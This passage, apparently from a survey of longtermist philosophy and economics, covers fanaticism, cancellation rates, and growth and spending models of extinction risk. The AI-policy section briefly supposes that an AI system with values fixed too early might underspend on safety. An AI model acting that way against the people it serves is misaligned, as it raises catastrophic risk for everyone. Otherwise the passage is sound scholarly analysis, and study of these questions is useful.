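$$\int_0^\infty a\,t^3 e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{6a}{r^4},$$

so halving the rate multiplies the value by sixteen instead of two. (The growth slows after about 1.3 million years, once the settlers have filled the Milky Way.) The extinction grant now wins if $r$ is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

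| Cancelling events | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The values are multiples of the health grant's value. Tarsney declined to choose a rate. He was fairly confident it is below one in a hundred per year, but saw no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as $10^{-20}$. Published estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe, which affects the rate, differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

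Someone unsure of the rate should average the values that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. The average rate is about one in 2,000, which would make the change worth about 2,000 years of benefit. But the average value is about 500,000 years, nearly all of it from the case in which civilisation is very stable, so uncertainty favours the long-term grant. Tarsney argued that it is overconfident to give space settlement less than one chance in a thousand. He argued that it is also overconfident, supposing settlement happens, to give less than one chance in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or lower. These two minimum credences make the extinction grant worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant.

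He concluded that the challenge is serious but not fatal for people who maximise expected value. It also affects which long-term projects look best. A reformed institution can slide back, or someone else might have reformed it a little later anyway, so the benefits of reform are probably cancelled at a much higher rate than those of preventing extinction. He added that people should perhaps care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because at a rate of one cancelling event per 100,000 years, nearly all the benefit arrives within the first million years or so.

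His models leave out cluelessness. He assumed precise probabilities and set aside the harmful side effects of work on existential risk. If a grant does harm on balance, $b$ is negative, and a low cancellation rate multiplies the harm just as it would a benefit.

### Invented numbers

In 2020, a critic of Greaves and MacAskill's first draft objected that anyone could use their reasoning to defund any charity by fiddling with the numbers. GiveWell bases its estimate of the cost of saving a life on careful measurement, whereas the draft's 1% chance of a world government, and 0.1% chance that improvements to it would last, did not come from data. The critic thought it a mistake to treat both as the same kind of number in one equation. The critic also argued that the expected size of the future is undefined rather than vast, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no natural way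 to say what share of them each kind makes up. For example, an infinite row of alternating black and white balls seems to be half black, but someone could rearrange the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one.

Tarsney's minimum credences partly answer the first point. He only had to claim that the chance of people settling space is at least one in a thousand. But that is still a judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. One of his conclusions also assumes at least a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy minds. An anonymous reviewer thought the probability might be as low as $10^{-1000}$, which would defeat that part of the argument. Tarsney called this overconfident but admitted that he could not derive his own figure from the evidence. The effect of the grant is nearly as uncertain. Estimates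 he cites for what $1 million could do to prevent extinction imply figures up to five million times higher than his.

A person who has a credence in each kind of future has already given each kind a weight, even if the set of futures is infinite. It is a separate question whether those credences are good, and data would help to answer it.

The remaining worry is that a large enough imagined payoff can outweigh any cause. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Spending it on a project with a one in $10^{30}$ chance of saving $10^{29}$ lives would save 0.1 lives in expectation, so the project comes out ahead. Expected value reasoning does have this implication, and some philosophers at the institute defended it.

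### The argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson began *In defence of fanaticism* while visiting the institute in 2020. The paper gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who can either buy bednets and save one life for certain or fund research into computers made from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future and might sustain infinitely many happy lives. Even if the chance that her gift makes the difference is one in $10^{100}$, the research has the higher expected value.

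Fanaticism, as he defines it, makes the same claim about finite payoffs. For any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some good so large that the tiny chance of it is better than having the modest good for certain. Many people think this absurd and reject expected value theory because of it. Wilkinson tried to show that fanaticism follows from much weaker assumptions:

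1. Saving one life for certain is good.
2. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 is better.
3. Some vastly larger number of lives, with a probability of 0.999999², is better again.
4. This step can be repeated as often as we like, and after about 14 million repetitions the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.
5. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

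The argument needs only transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) and the claim that a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. An opponent can deny the second claim by saying that at some point no payoff is large enough. Wilkinson conceded that giving up this claim might seem a minor loss.

His next argument makes fanaticism harder to reject. Suppose that saving any number of lives with a probability of one in a million is never better than saving one life for certain, and that a million headaches are as bad as one death. If a one-in-a-million chance of saving some huge number of lives is better than curing one headache for certain, we can multiply both benefits by a million. The certain benefit is then worth one life, so by assumption the gamble is no longer better, although the two choices differ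 only in scale. If no such gamble is better than curing the headache, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that the smallest benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson thought both results more absurd than fanaticism.

He also argued that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but they are weaker evidence against intuitions about a probability of one in $10^{100}$, because there is no agreed standard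 for handling it well.

### Timid, reckless or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a similar sequence. A man on his deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and he dies that night. The paper grew out of a chapter of Beckstead's dissertation, and Thomas credited him with its main ideas in a talk on the paper.

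Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, because a slight fall in probability outweighs any gain, however large. On an intransitive theory, each trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. They left intransitivity to other writers, mainly Larry Temkin, and worked out the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

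The most natural form of timidity puts a ceiling on value, so that the ten-billionth happy year adds almost nothing. The value of an action then depends on things it cannot affect. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world would already be near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. A ceiling also leads to extreme caution. If a coin toss gave ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, raising the prize to $10^{80}$ happy years and adding one second of misery on tails would make the bet worse.

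Even with a ceiling on value, long shots can still affect decisions. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. If the theory is false, the world is near its ceiling and nothing anyone does now matters much. An act that helps a few people only if the theory is true might therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if it is false.

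Recklessness leads to problems with infinity. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though every prize is finite. Whatever the player wins, she would rather swap it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas proved that any reckless theory must either allow gambles that, like this one, are better than each of their possible results, or deny that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good no matter what happens.

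Beckstead and Thomas also showed that reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Someone who supports AI safety because she follows expected value wherever it leads has no obvious reason to stop there when she could look for projects like the positronium research, which have some chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas weren't sure how much difference this makes in ordinary situations, but a fanatical funder who prefers AI safety still has to explain why the possibility of infinite payoffs doesn't determine her choice.

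The institute's researchers did not settle on one solution. Beckstead and Thomas described the drawbacks of each option without choosing one. Tarsney argued in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney had earlier looked for a middle position in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). That position rests on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone accepts this principle, because it doesn't require a view on how to trade the probability of an outcome against the size of its value.

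On its own, the principle doesn't decide between a sure gain of $v$ and a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of an enormous gain. But an altruist who cares about the total value of the world is also unsure how good the rest of it is, including the distant past and other galaxies. Call that unknown amount $B$. At any level $u$, the sure gain raises the chance that the total reaches $u$ by

$$P(u - v \le B < u),$$

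the chance that the rest of the world falls short by no more than $v$. If its prize is large enough, the gamble raises that chance by $\varepsilon \, P(B < u)$. When $B$ is spread very widely, the first quantity is smaller than the second at every level, and the gamble dominates. Wilkinson reports that this happens, for example, if $B$ follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose scale is at least $v/\varepsilon$. For one life against a one-in-a-billion chance, the scale would have to be a billion lives.

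A Cauchy distribution has no mean, so the expected value of the world is undefined in this case, as the 2020 critic claimed it was for the future. The two options can still be ranked, because dominance compares the probabilities of reaching each level of value and doesn't need an average.

On Tarsney's view, people may ignore small chances of large gains only when their uncertainty about the rest of the world is too small for the gamble to dominate. The more uncertain they are, the more often they are required to maximize expected value. He thought that uncertainty about the universe is probably great enough that even opponents of fanaticism must prioritize existential risk when it has the higher expected value, but called this conclusion "not particularly robust". According to Wilkinson, the requirement covers many gambles with a chance of at least one in a billion, and probably some with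 much lower chances. The AI estimate that Greaves and MacAskill used implies that $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is within that range, but Tarsney's own figure for a grant of that size, $2 \times 10^{-14}$, is far below one in a billion.

Wilkinson used the same result to argue against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose one of them is unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty has the right shape, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the gamble. Yet she knows that if she spent years finding out how well life went there, she would no longer prefer it, whatever she learnt. Wilkinson thought it irrational to hold a preference while knowing that any further information would reverse it.

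Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined this argument together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies, and found that the general principles behind both conflict with fanaticism. For example, a fanatic with tickets to two independent St Petersburg gambles knows that once she learns what the first pays, she will prefer the second, whatever the amount. If she ought to adopt now any preference that she is sure to have later, she must already prefer the second ticket. By the same reasoning, she must also prefer the first to the second. A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, but then needs a reason for the limit other than saving the conclusion.

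### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people would treat very small chances as zero. This proposal has included a threshold since the 18th century, and Beckstead and Thomas described its most obvious flaw. Any outcome can be divided into versions that differ in detail until each has a probability below the threshold, so that every outcome is ignored. They repaired the proposal by ranking a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only a small share at each end, except to break ties. The repaired version is still timid, because a chance just below the threshold of saving $10^{80}$ lives is no better than a chance a trillionth of a per cent higher of saving one life.

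The philosopher Petra Kosonen took up the question that matters to a longtermist. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), according to a summary on the EA Forum, she argued that longtermism survives even if people discount small probabilities. Whether it does depends on which probability they discount. Take a threshold of one in 100,000, which Beckstead and Thomas used as an illustration, and apply it to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates:

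- A donor who ignores any *kind of catastrophe* less likely than the threshold stops worrying about asteroids, at 1 in 15 billion this century, but not about pandemics (1 in 22,000) or AI (1 in 1,000). If she raised the threshold to one in 10,000, she would ignore pandemics too.
- A donor who ignores any *difference she makes* below the threshold won't give $10,000 to AI safety, because it lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion. Even $1 billion only just reaches the threshold. If 100,000 donors with $10,000 each followed this rule, none of them would give, although together they would have a billion dollars.
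- A donor who uses the repaired version ranks *ways the world could turn out*. Extinction has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so it is not among the outcomes that she sets aside, and each small reduction in its probability counts in full. Asteroid detection counts as well, because extinction is just as bad whatever the cause. She loses only the most extreme futures, such as a galaxy full of digital minds if she thinks that less likely than one in 100,000.

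The third donor has the best reason for her choice of probability, because she looks at the odds for the world, as Greaves and MacAskill recommended, and not at her own chance of making a difference. Her case for AI safety does not rest on a tiny probability of catastrophe, but it still depends on a guess that spending lowers the risk.

### What would change a grant

Tarsney's cancellation rate can change a funder's decision if the grant's effect on risk is very small. A funder who accepts his figure of $2 \times 10^{-14}$ per million dollars needs to know whether civilisation will be stable and spread through space, because the answer determines whether to fund extinction risk reduction or public health. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, that question matters much less. Even if civilisation stays at its present size, a million dollars then gives 60 years of healthy life per year,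 which matches the health grant at a cancellation rate of 0.6% per year. At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, the AI grant would still match the health grant if the estimate of its effect on risk were 60 times too high. The funder would learn more by checking that estimate than by refining the model of the far future.

The rate also helps in choosing between two long-term projects, since it favours the one whose results are harder to undo. This is a reason to ask applicants who want to reform an institution how long the reform would last, and whether someone else would soon have achieved it anyway.

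The arguments about fanaticism are less useful to a large funder. They concern whether some payoff is big enough to justify any given risk, and don't help the funder estimate either. A government that thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation can act on that estimate without a theory of probabilities near $10^{-20}$, just as it pays for flood defences against rare storms. The arguments would matter to a funder considering a proposal like the positronium research, or to one whose case for a project depends on the least likely futures. A funder can test for this dependence by recalculating without those futures, as Greaves and MacAskill did with their restricted estimate of the future population.

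## Economic models of growth and extinction risk, 2019–2025

Tarsney left readers to choose the rate at which later events, such as another catastrophe, cancel what a grant achieves. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on what people invent and how much they spend on protecting themselves. Growth theory deals with both, and from 2019 a few economists used it to study whether people must choose between safety and speed, as Bostrom had supposed in *Astronomical Waste*.

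Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, wrote the first of these models with Trammell as his mentor and with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, made the yearly risk of catastrophe rise with consumption and fall with society's output of safety goods. In the notation of Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the risk is

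$$m = \tilde m\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is consumption, $H$ is safety goods and the other symbols are constants. With moderate values for the constants, the risk rises and then falls as the economy grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

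### Passing through dangerous technologies faster

Trammell joined as co-author and they rebuilt the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, began with a version that has no economics in it. Let $A$ be the level of technology, and let $\delta(A)$ be the yearly rate of catastrophe at that level. The chance of never having a catastrophe is

$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt.$$

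$X$ is the cumulative risk. If it is 0.43, the chance of survival is 65%. If the yearly rate stays at 0.1% forever, $X$ is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, so long-term survival is possible only if the rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep $X$ finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then added up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

$$X = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

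where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances. Each level contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there. If humanity has to get through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year, taking twenty years adds 0.04 to $X$ and taking ten adds 0.02. Faster progress therefore lowers $X$ if it is finite. If $X$ is infinite, a temporary burst of speed makes no difference, but a permanent acceleration can sometimes make the total finite and so make survival possible. Stopping keeps the yearly risk above zero forever, which makes a catastrophe certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

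The argument is only about total risk. People living through an acceleration might still face a higher yearly risk, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner. The argument also assumes, without justification, that advanced technology eventually becomes safe.

### When a richer society buys more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that safety is a luxury. In their main model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share $x$ of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning dangerous ways of producing things:

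$$C = A x, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

The simulation sets $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk if $x$ stays the same, and halving $x$ cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology but keeps its consumption constant therefore halves its risk.

How much people choose to give up depends on $\gamma$, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When income doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much as before if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. At first, people are poor enough that consumption matters more to them than safety, so a planner acting for them spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. Later, the planner spends up to the point where

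$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v.$$

The left side is the benefit of a proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk it brings, where $v$ is the value of civilisation's future. If $\gamma$ is above 1, wellbeing per person has a ceiling, so $v$ levels off and $\delta$ has to fall as consumption grows. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, the risk halves each time consumption quadruples. Because consumption keeps growing exponentially, the cumulative risk is finite and civilisation may survive.

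Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes 2% growth and a 2% discount rate. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today, starts to fall around 2049, and in the long run declines by 0.4% a year. The chance of survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's formula, a decade's delay was only as bad as raising risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, a longtermist should value faster technological progress almost entirely because it makes people safer.

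In the simulation, maintaining this safety eventually requires halving the share of potential output that people consume about every 58 years. Yet the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, even as the risk rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner called this delay potentially unappealing and attributed it to their risk equation. A small change to the equation would make spending start earlier without affecting the long run.

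### When faster growth does not help

The result fails if $\gamma$ is 1 or less. At 1, the yearly risk falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow for the total risk over all years to be finite. Below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. In both cases catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner. The result also fails if $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, because safety spending then cannot keep up with new dangers unless consumption falls towards zero.

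It can also fail if some things speed up and others do not. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, and safety measures multiply the risk by $(1+t)^{-2}$ regardless of $k$. If $k$ is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. Raising $k$ to 0.8 lowers that chance to 0.7%, and if $k$ is 1 or more, the chance is zero. This matters a great deal for AI, because companies could make AI more capable much faster than governments learn to regulate it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns progress that speeds up in all areas.

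Another possibility is that making a discovery is the dangerous part, while living with it afterwards is fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner called this transition risk and represented it by adding the speed of progress to the equation:

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\zeta}x^{\beta}.$$

If $\zeta$ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed makes no difference to total risk. If $\zeta$ is 1.5, going twice as fast multiplies the yearly risk by 2.8 and halves the time, so total risk rises by about 40%. Once society is spending on safety, the value of $\zeta$ above which speed does harm rises from 1 to $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, or 5 with the simulation's $\beta$ and $\gamma$. But in the simulation that spending hasn't begun yet, so today the threshold would still be 1. The higher threshold also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once,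 such as testing wastewater for pathogens, and not on equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

Stopping discovery altogether is the safest course if all the danger comes from making discoveries, but it makes eventual catastrophe certain if the danger comes from having dangerous technology. Someone deciding whether to support a pause in AI development therefore needs to know which kind of risk AI poses, which the growth model can't determine.

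Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assumed that a planner chooses the best policy. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that presented the first version, objected that fear of losing a war can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner pointed out that humans may not choose the policy. If developers fix an AI system's values before anyone realises that consumption raises the risk, the system may spend too little on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that bad policy could overturn their result, but only if the failure was severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. That is true in their model, but it does not settle whether failures of AI policy would be that severe and lasting.

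In 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the tradeoff between growth and survival "typically illusory". In the abstract of a new version (2025), they wrote more carefully that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that there is no tradeoff below it. This allows for a tradeoff above that rate, and growth in an AI boom might exceed it.

### Jones's gamble on AI

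In rich countries, output per person has long grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly steady share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, reviewed how AI might end either pattern. For example, if machines could easily replace workers, they could build more machines, and output would no longer be limited by the number of people.

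In the 2023 working paper of *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He assumed that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and noted that reaching 10% without AI would require the research workforce to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

In his simpler model, society decides how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. With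 $\gamma$ at 1, it stops after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With $\gamma$ at 2, it stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss starts at 12%, and society should never run the AI.

In the richer model, society chooses once between using AI, which carries a one-off risk that everyone dies, and continuing with 2% growth. Jones calculated the highest risk worth taking, including for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

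| Curvature $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The row for $\gamma = 2$ shows why infinite wealth is worth so little. With today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing per year is $7 - 1/c$, which is 6 now and can never exceed 7. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a future with wellbeing of 7 throughout is worth $7/0.02 = 350$, and the future without AI is worth 325. Even infinite consumption therefore justifies an extinction risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1%.

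Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value has no such ceiling. Jones considered an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. This lowers the discount rate, which includes the death rate, from 2% to 1.5%. A future at the ceiling is then worth $7/0.015 = 467$, and a 30.4% risk becomes acceptable.

Cutting the discount rate to 0.55%, which gives the future more weight, lowers the highest acceptable risk in the singularity case with $\gamma = 2$ from 7.1% to 3.1% if longer lives are left out, but raises it from 30.4% to 91% if they are included. Jones kept the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He also gave an example with a fixed number of births each year, in which doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

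Such high figures come from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could have the same medical advances later, with a safer AI, they would have much less reason to gamble. Jones acknowledged that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, but he did not model this. If a delay is added to his model with $\gamma = 2$, 10% growth and no increase in lifespan, waiting ten years reduces the value of the future by about 1.6%, so someone facing a 5% risk should wait if that would lower the risk to about 4.1% or less. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* also considered pauses. After an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

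Jones noted that people with different incomes would disagree about the gamble. A poor person gains more from extra consumption and so would accept more risk, but the people deciding whether to build such systems are mostly in rich countries.

### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that people would build AI and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. He began with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of output. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head.

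Only some of the risk may be avoidable, and money may not remove it efficiently. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they count for as much as one more generation the size of today's, the best share rises to 29.5%.

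Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the main inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. The average best share was 8.1%, and in 65% of runs it was at least 1%. But in a third of runs the best share was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he would not name an exact figure but called it "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

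Jones's paper makes the case for AI safety without relying on the distant future, and so avoids the disputes over population ethics and tiny probabilities. But its answer depends on how well spending works, and published estimates of that differ enormously. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would remove at least 1% of the risk from AI. On Jones's main assumptions, the first billion removes about 0.001%, roughly 800 times less. He also found that spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1%, the figure Greaves and MacAskill used. Their estimate supports a great deal of spending because they expected money to work much better and counted future people.

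Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised further doubts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He observed that Covid deaths were easy to identify, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve. Many proposals for safer AI would also affect how companies develop it, so spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down. He offered climate change as another comparison, since the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of its output on limiting it.

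### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Value | Source | Where the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of utility, $\gamma$ | 1.5 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner); 1 to 3 (Jones) | Macroeconomic estimates | At 1 |
| Effects of technology and safety on risk, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 1 and 2 | Chosen partly to make the graph clear | If $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$ |
| Yearly risk today | 0.1% | A figure used by the economist Nicholas Stern | Changes the odds of survival, but not the case for speed |
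| Extinction risk per year of running AI | 1% or 2% | "Completely made up", in Jones's words | At about 1.7% |
| Share of avoidable AI risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | Assumed | Below about 15%, spend nothing |

The evidence on $\gamma$, the best-studied input, conflicts. Macroeconomists commonly put it between 1 and 2, but Lashkari pointed out that it can also be estimated from how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. Studies suggest that a 10% rise in income raises the value people put on their lives by about 5–10%, which implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.3 to 0.8. If that is right, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner never makes civilisation safe enough to survive, and Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth. Jones found the latter conclusion unappealing and took it as a reason to prefer a higher $\gamma$, but this is a moral judgement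 rather than evidence from people's behaviour. Both kinds of evidence come from people with ordinary incomes, so they are a poor guide to the preferences of someone 55 times richer.

The models show that, under their assumptions, a permanent halt is not a safe default if dangerous technology already exists, and that spending very large sums on AI safety can be worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves. They don't establish how dangerous AI is or what reduces the danger, and a government would need to know both to set a budget.

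### Whether extinction is a special case

Strong longtermists single out extinction because it removes every later generation, whereas humanity can recover from most other disasters. Alexandrie and Eden tested this reasoning with standard models of population growth in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), later published as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They found that preventing deaths in other ways can also have permanent benefits, large enough to make it at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

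For example, suppose a disease kills 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, and birth and death rates then return to normal. If those rates do not depend on population size, every later generation will be 1% smaller than it would have been. The expected loss is the same as from a 1% chance of extinction, however long humanity lasts.

If the population instead returns to the level that the Earth can support, closing 2% of the gap each year, the total loss is about $80 \text{ million}/0.02 = 4$ billion years of life. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of $8 \times 10^{16}$ years of life if eight billion people would otherwise have lived on Earth for a billion years. The special importance of extinction therefore depends on the assumption that the population would at least partly recover from smaller disasters.

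Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, or about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ of the world's population, while the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by $10^{-12}$. If population losses last forever, bednets do about three times as much good, ignoring any effect on how many children parents have. The size of the future cancels out, as it did in Bostrom's comparison of safety and speed.

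The assumption that losses never fade is hard to believe over a billion years. If land, energy or the number of reachable stars eventually limits the population, it will hardly matter whether its members descend from eight billion people or slightly fewer. The futures that longtermists value most have such limits. Alexandrie and Eden's finding is a stronger objection to those who expect an Earth-bound population whose size depends mainly on birth rates. They would also need a view on whether saving lives leads to more descendants, which was Greaves's example of complex cluelessness.

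### Discounting and patient philanthropy

Economists discount the future for two separate reasons, which a standard formula adds together:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate on money, $\rho$ is impatience and $g$ is growth in consumption. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values, $r$ is $2\% + 1.5 \times 2\% = 5\%$. The growth term adds 3% because later people will be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. Greaves and MacAskill's objection to discounting wellbeing applies only to the 2% for impatience.

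Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted that a society spends more on safety when it becomes richer or more patient. In their simulation, once safety spending is well under way, doubling technology lowers the yearly risk by about 13%, while halving the discount rate $\rho$ eventually lowers it by about 43%. Persuading a government to use a lower discount rate would therefore reduce risk more than making the country twice as rich.

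Other people's impatience also lets patient donors do more good by investing and giving later. A fund earning 5% a year grows about 11.5-fold in 50 years. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the people it could help will be 2.7 times richer by then. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, each pound will do them less than a quarter as much good, so the fund will do about 2.6 times as much good as the original gift would today. The gain comes from the 2 percentage points of the interest rate that compensate for other people's impatience.

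Trammell (2020) argued in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a patient donor has to consider how his spending affects that of others who fund the same cause. If he pays for a clinic now, a less patient government may spend less on clinics. Trammell (2021) concluded in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that, in the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient one spends nothing later. Impatient funders then have the advantage of moving first, because they can use up their own money and leave later costs to the patient one.

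Waiting also has risks. A government might tax or seize the fund, or its managers might stop sharing its founder's goals. In the example above, waiting 50 years stops being worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing the money in either way is above about 1.9%, or 0.9% if $\gamma$ is 2. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell said that the likely benefits outweigh these dangers, partly because later donors will know more. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such funds fail, so a donor can't tell whether her risk is above or below the limit.

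Waiting to give is harder to justify for existential risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing such risk changes over time. At a 5% return, $1 million grows to $1.63 million in ten years. A donor concerned about AI gains by waiting those ten years only if the cost of the same reduction in risk rises by less than 63% and the danger has not arrived by then, though in Jones's main case it arrives in exactly ten years.

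## Whether this century is unusually dangerous, 2019–2024

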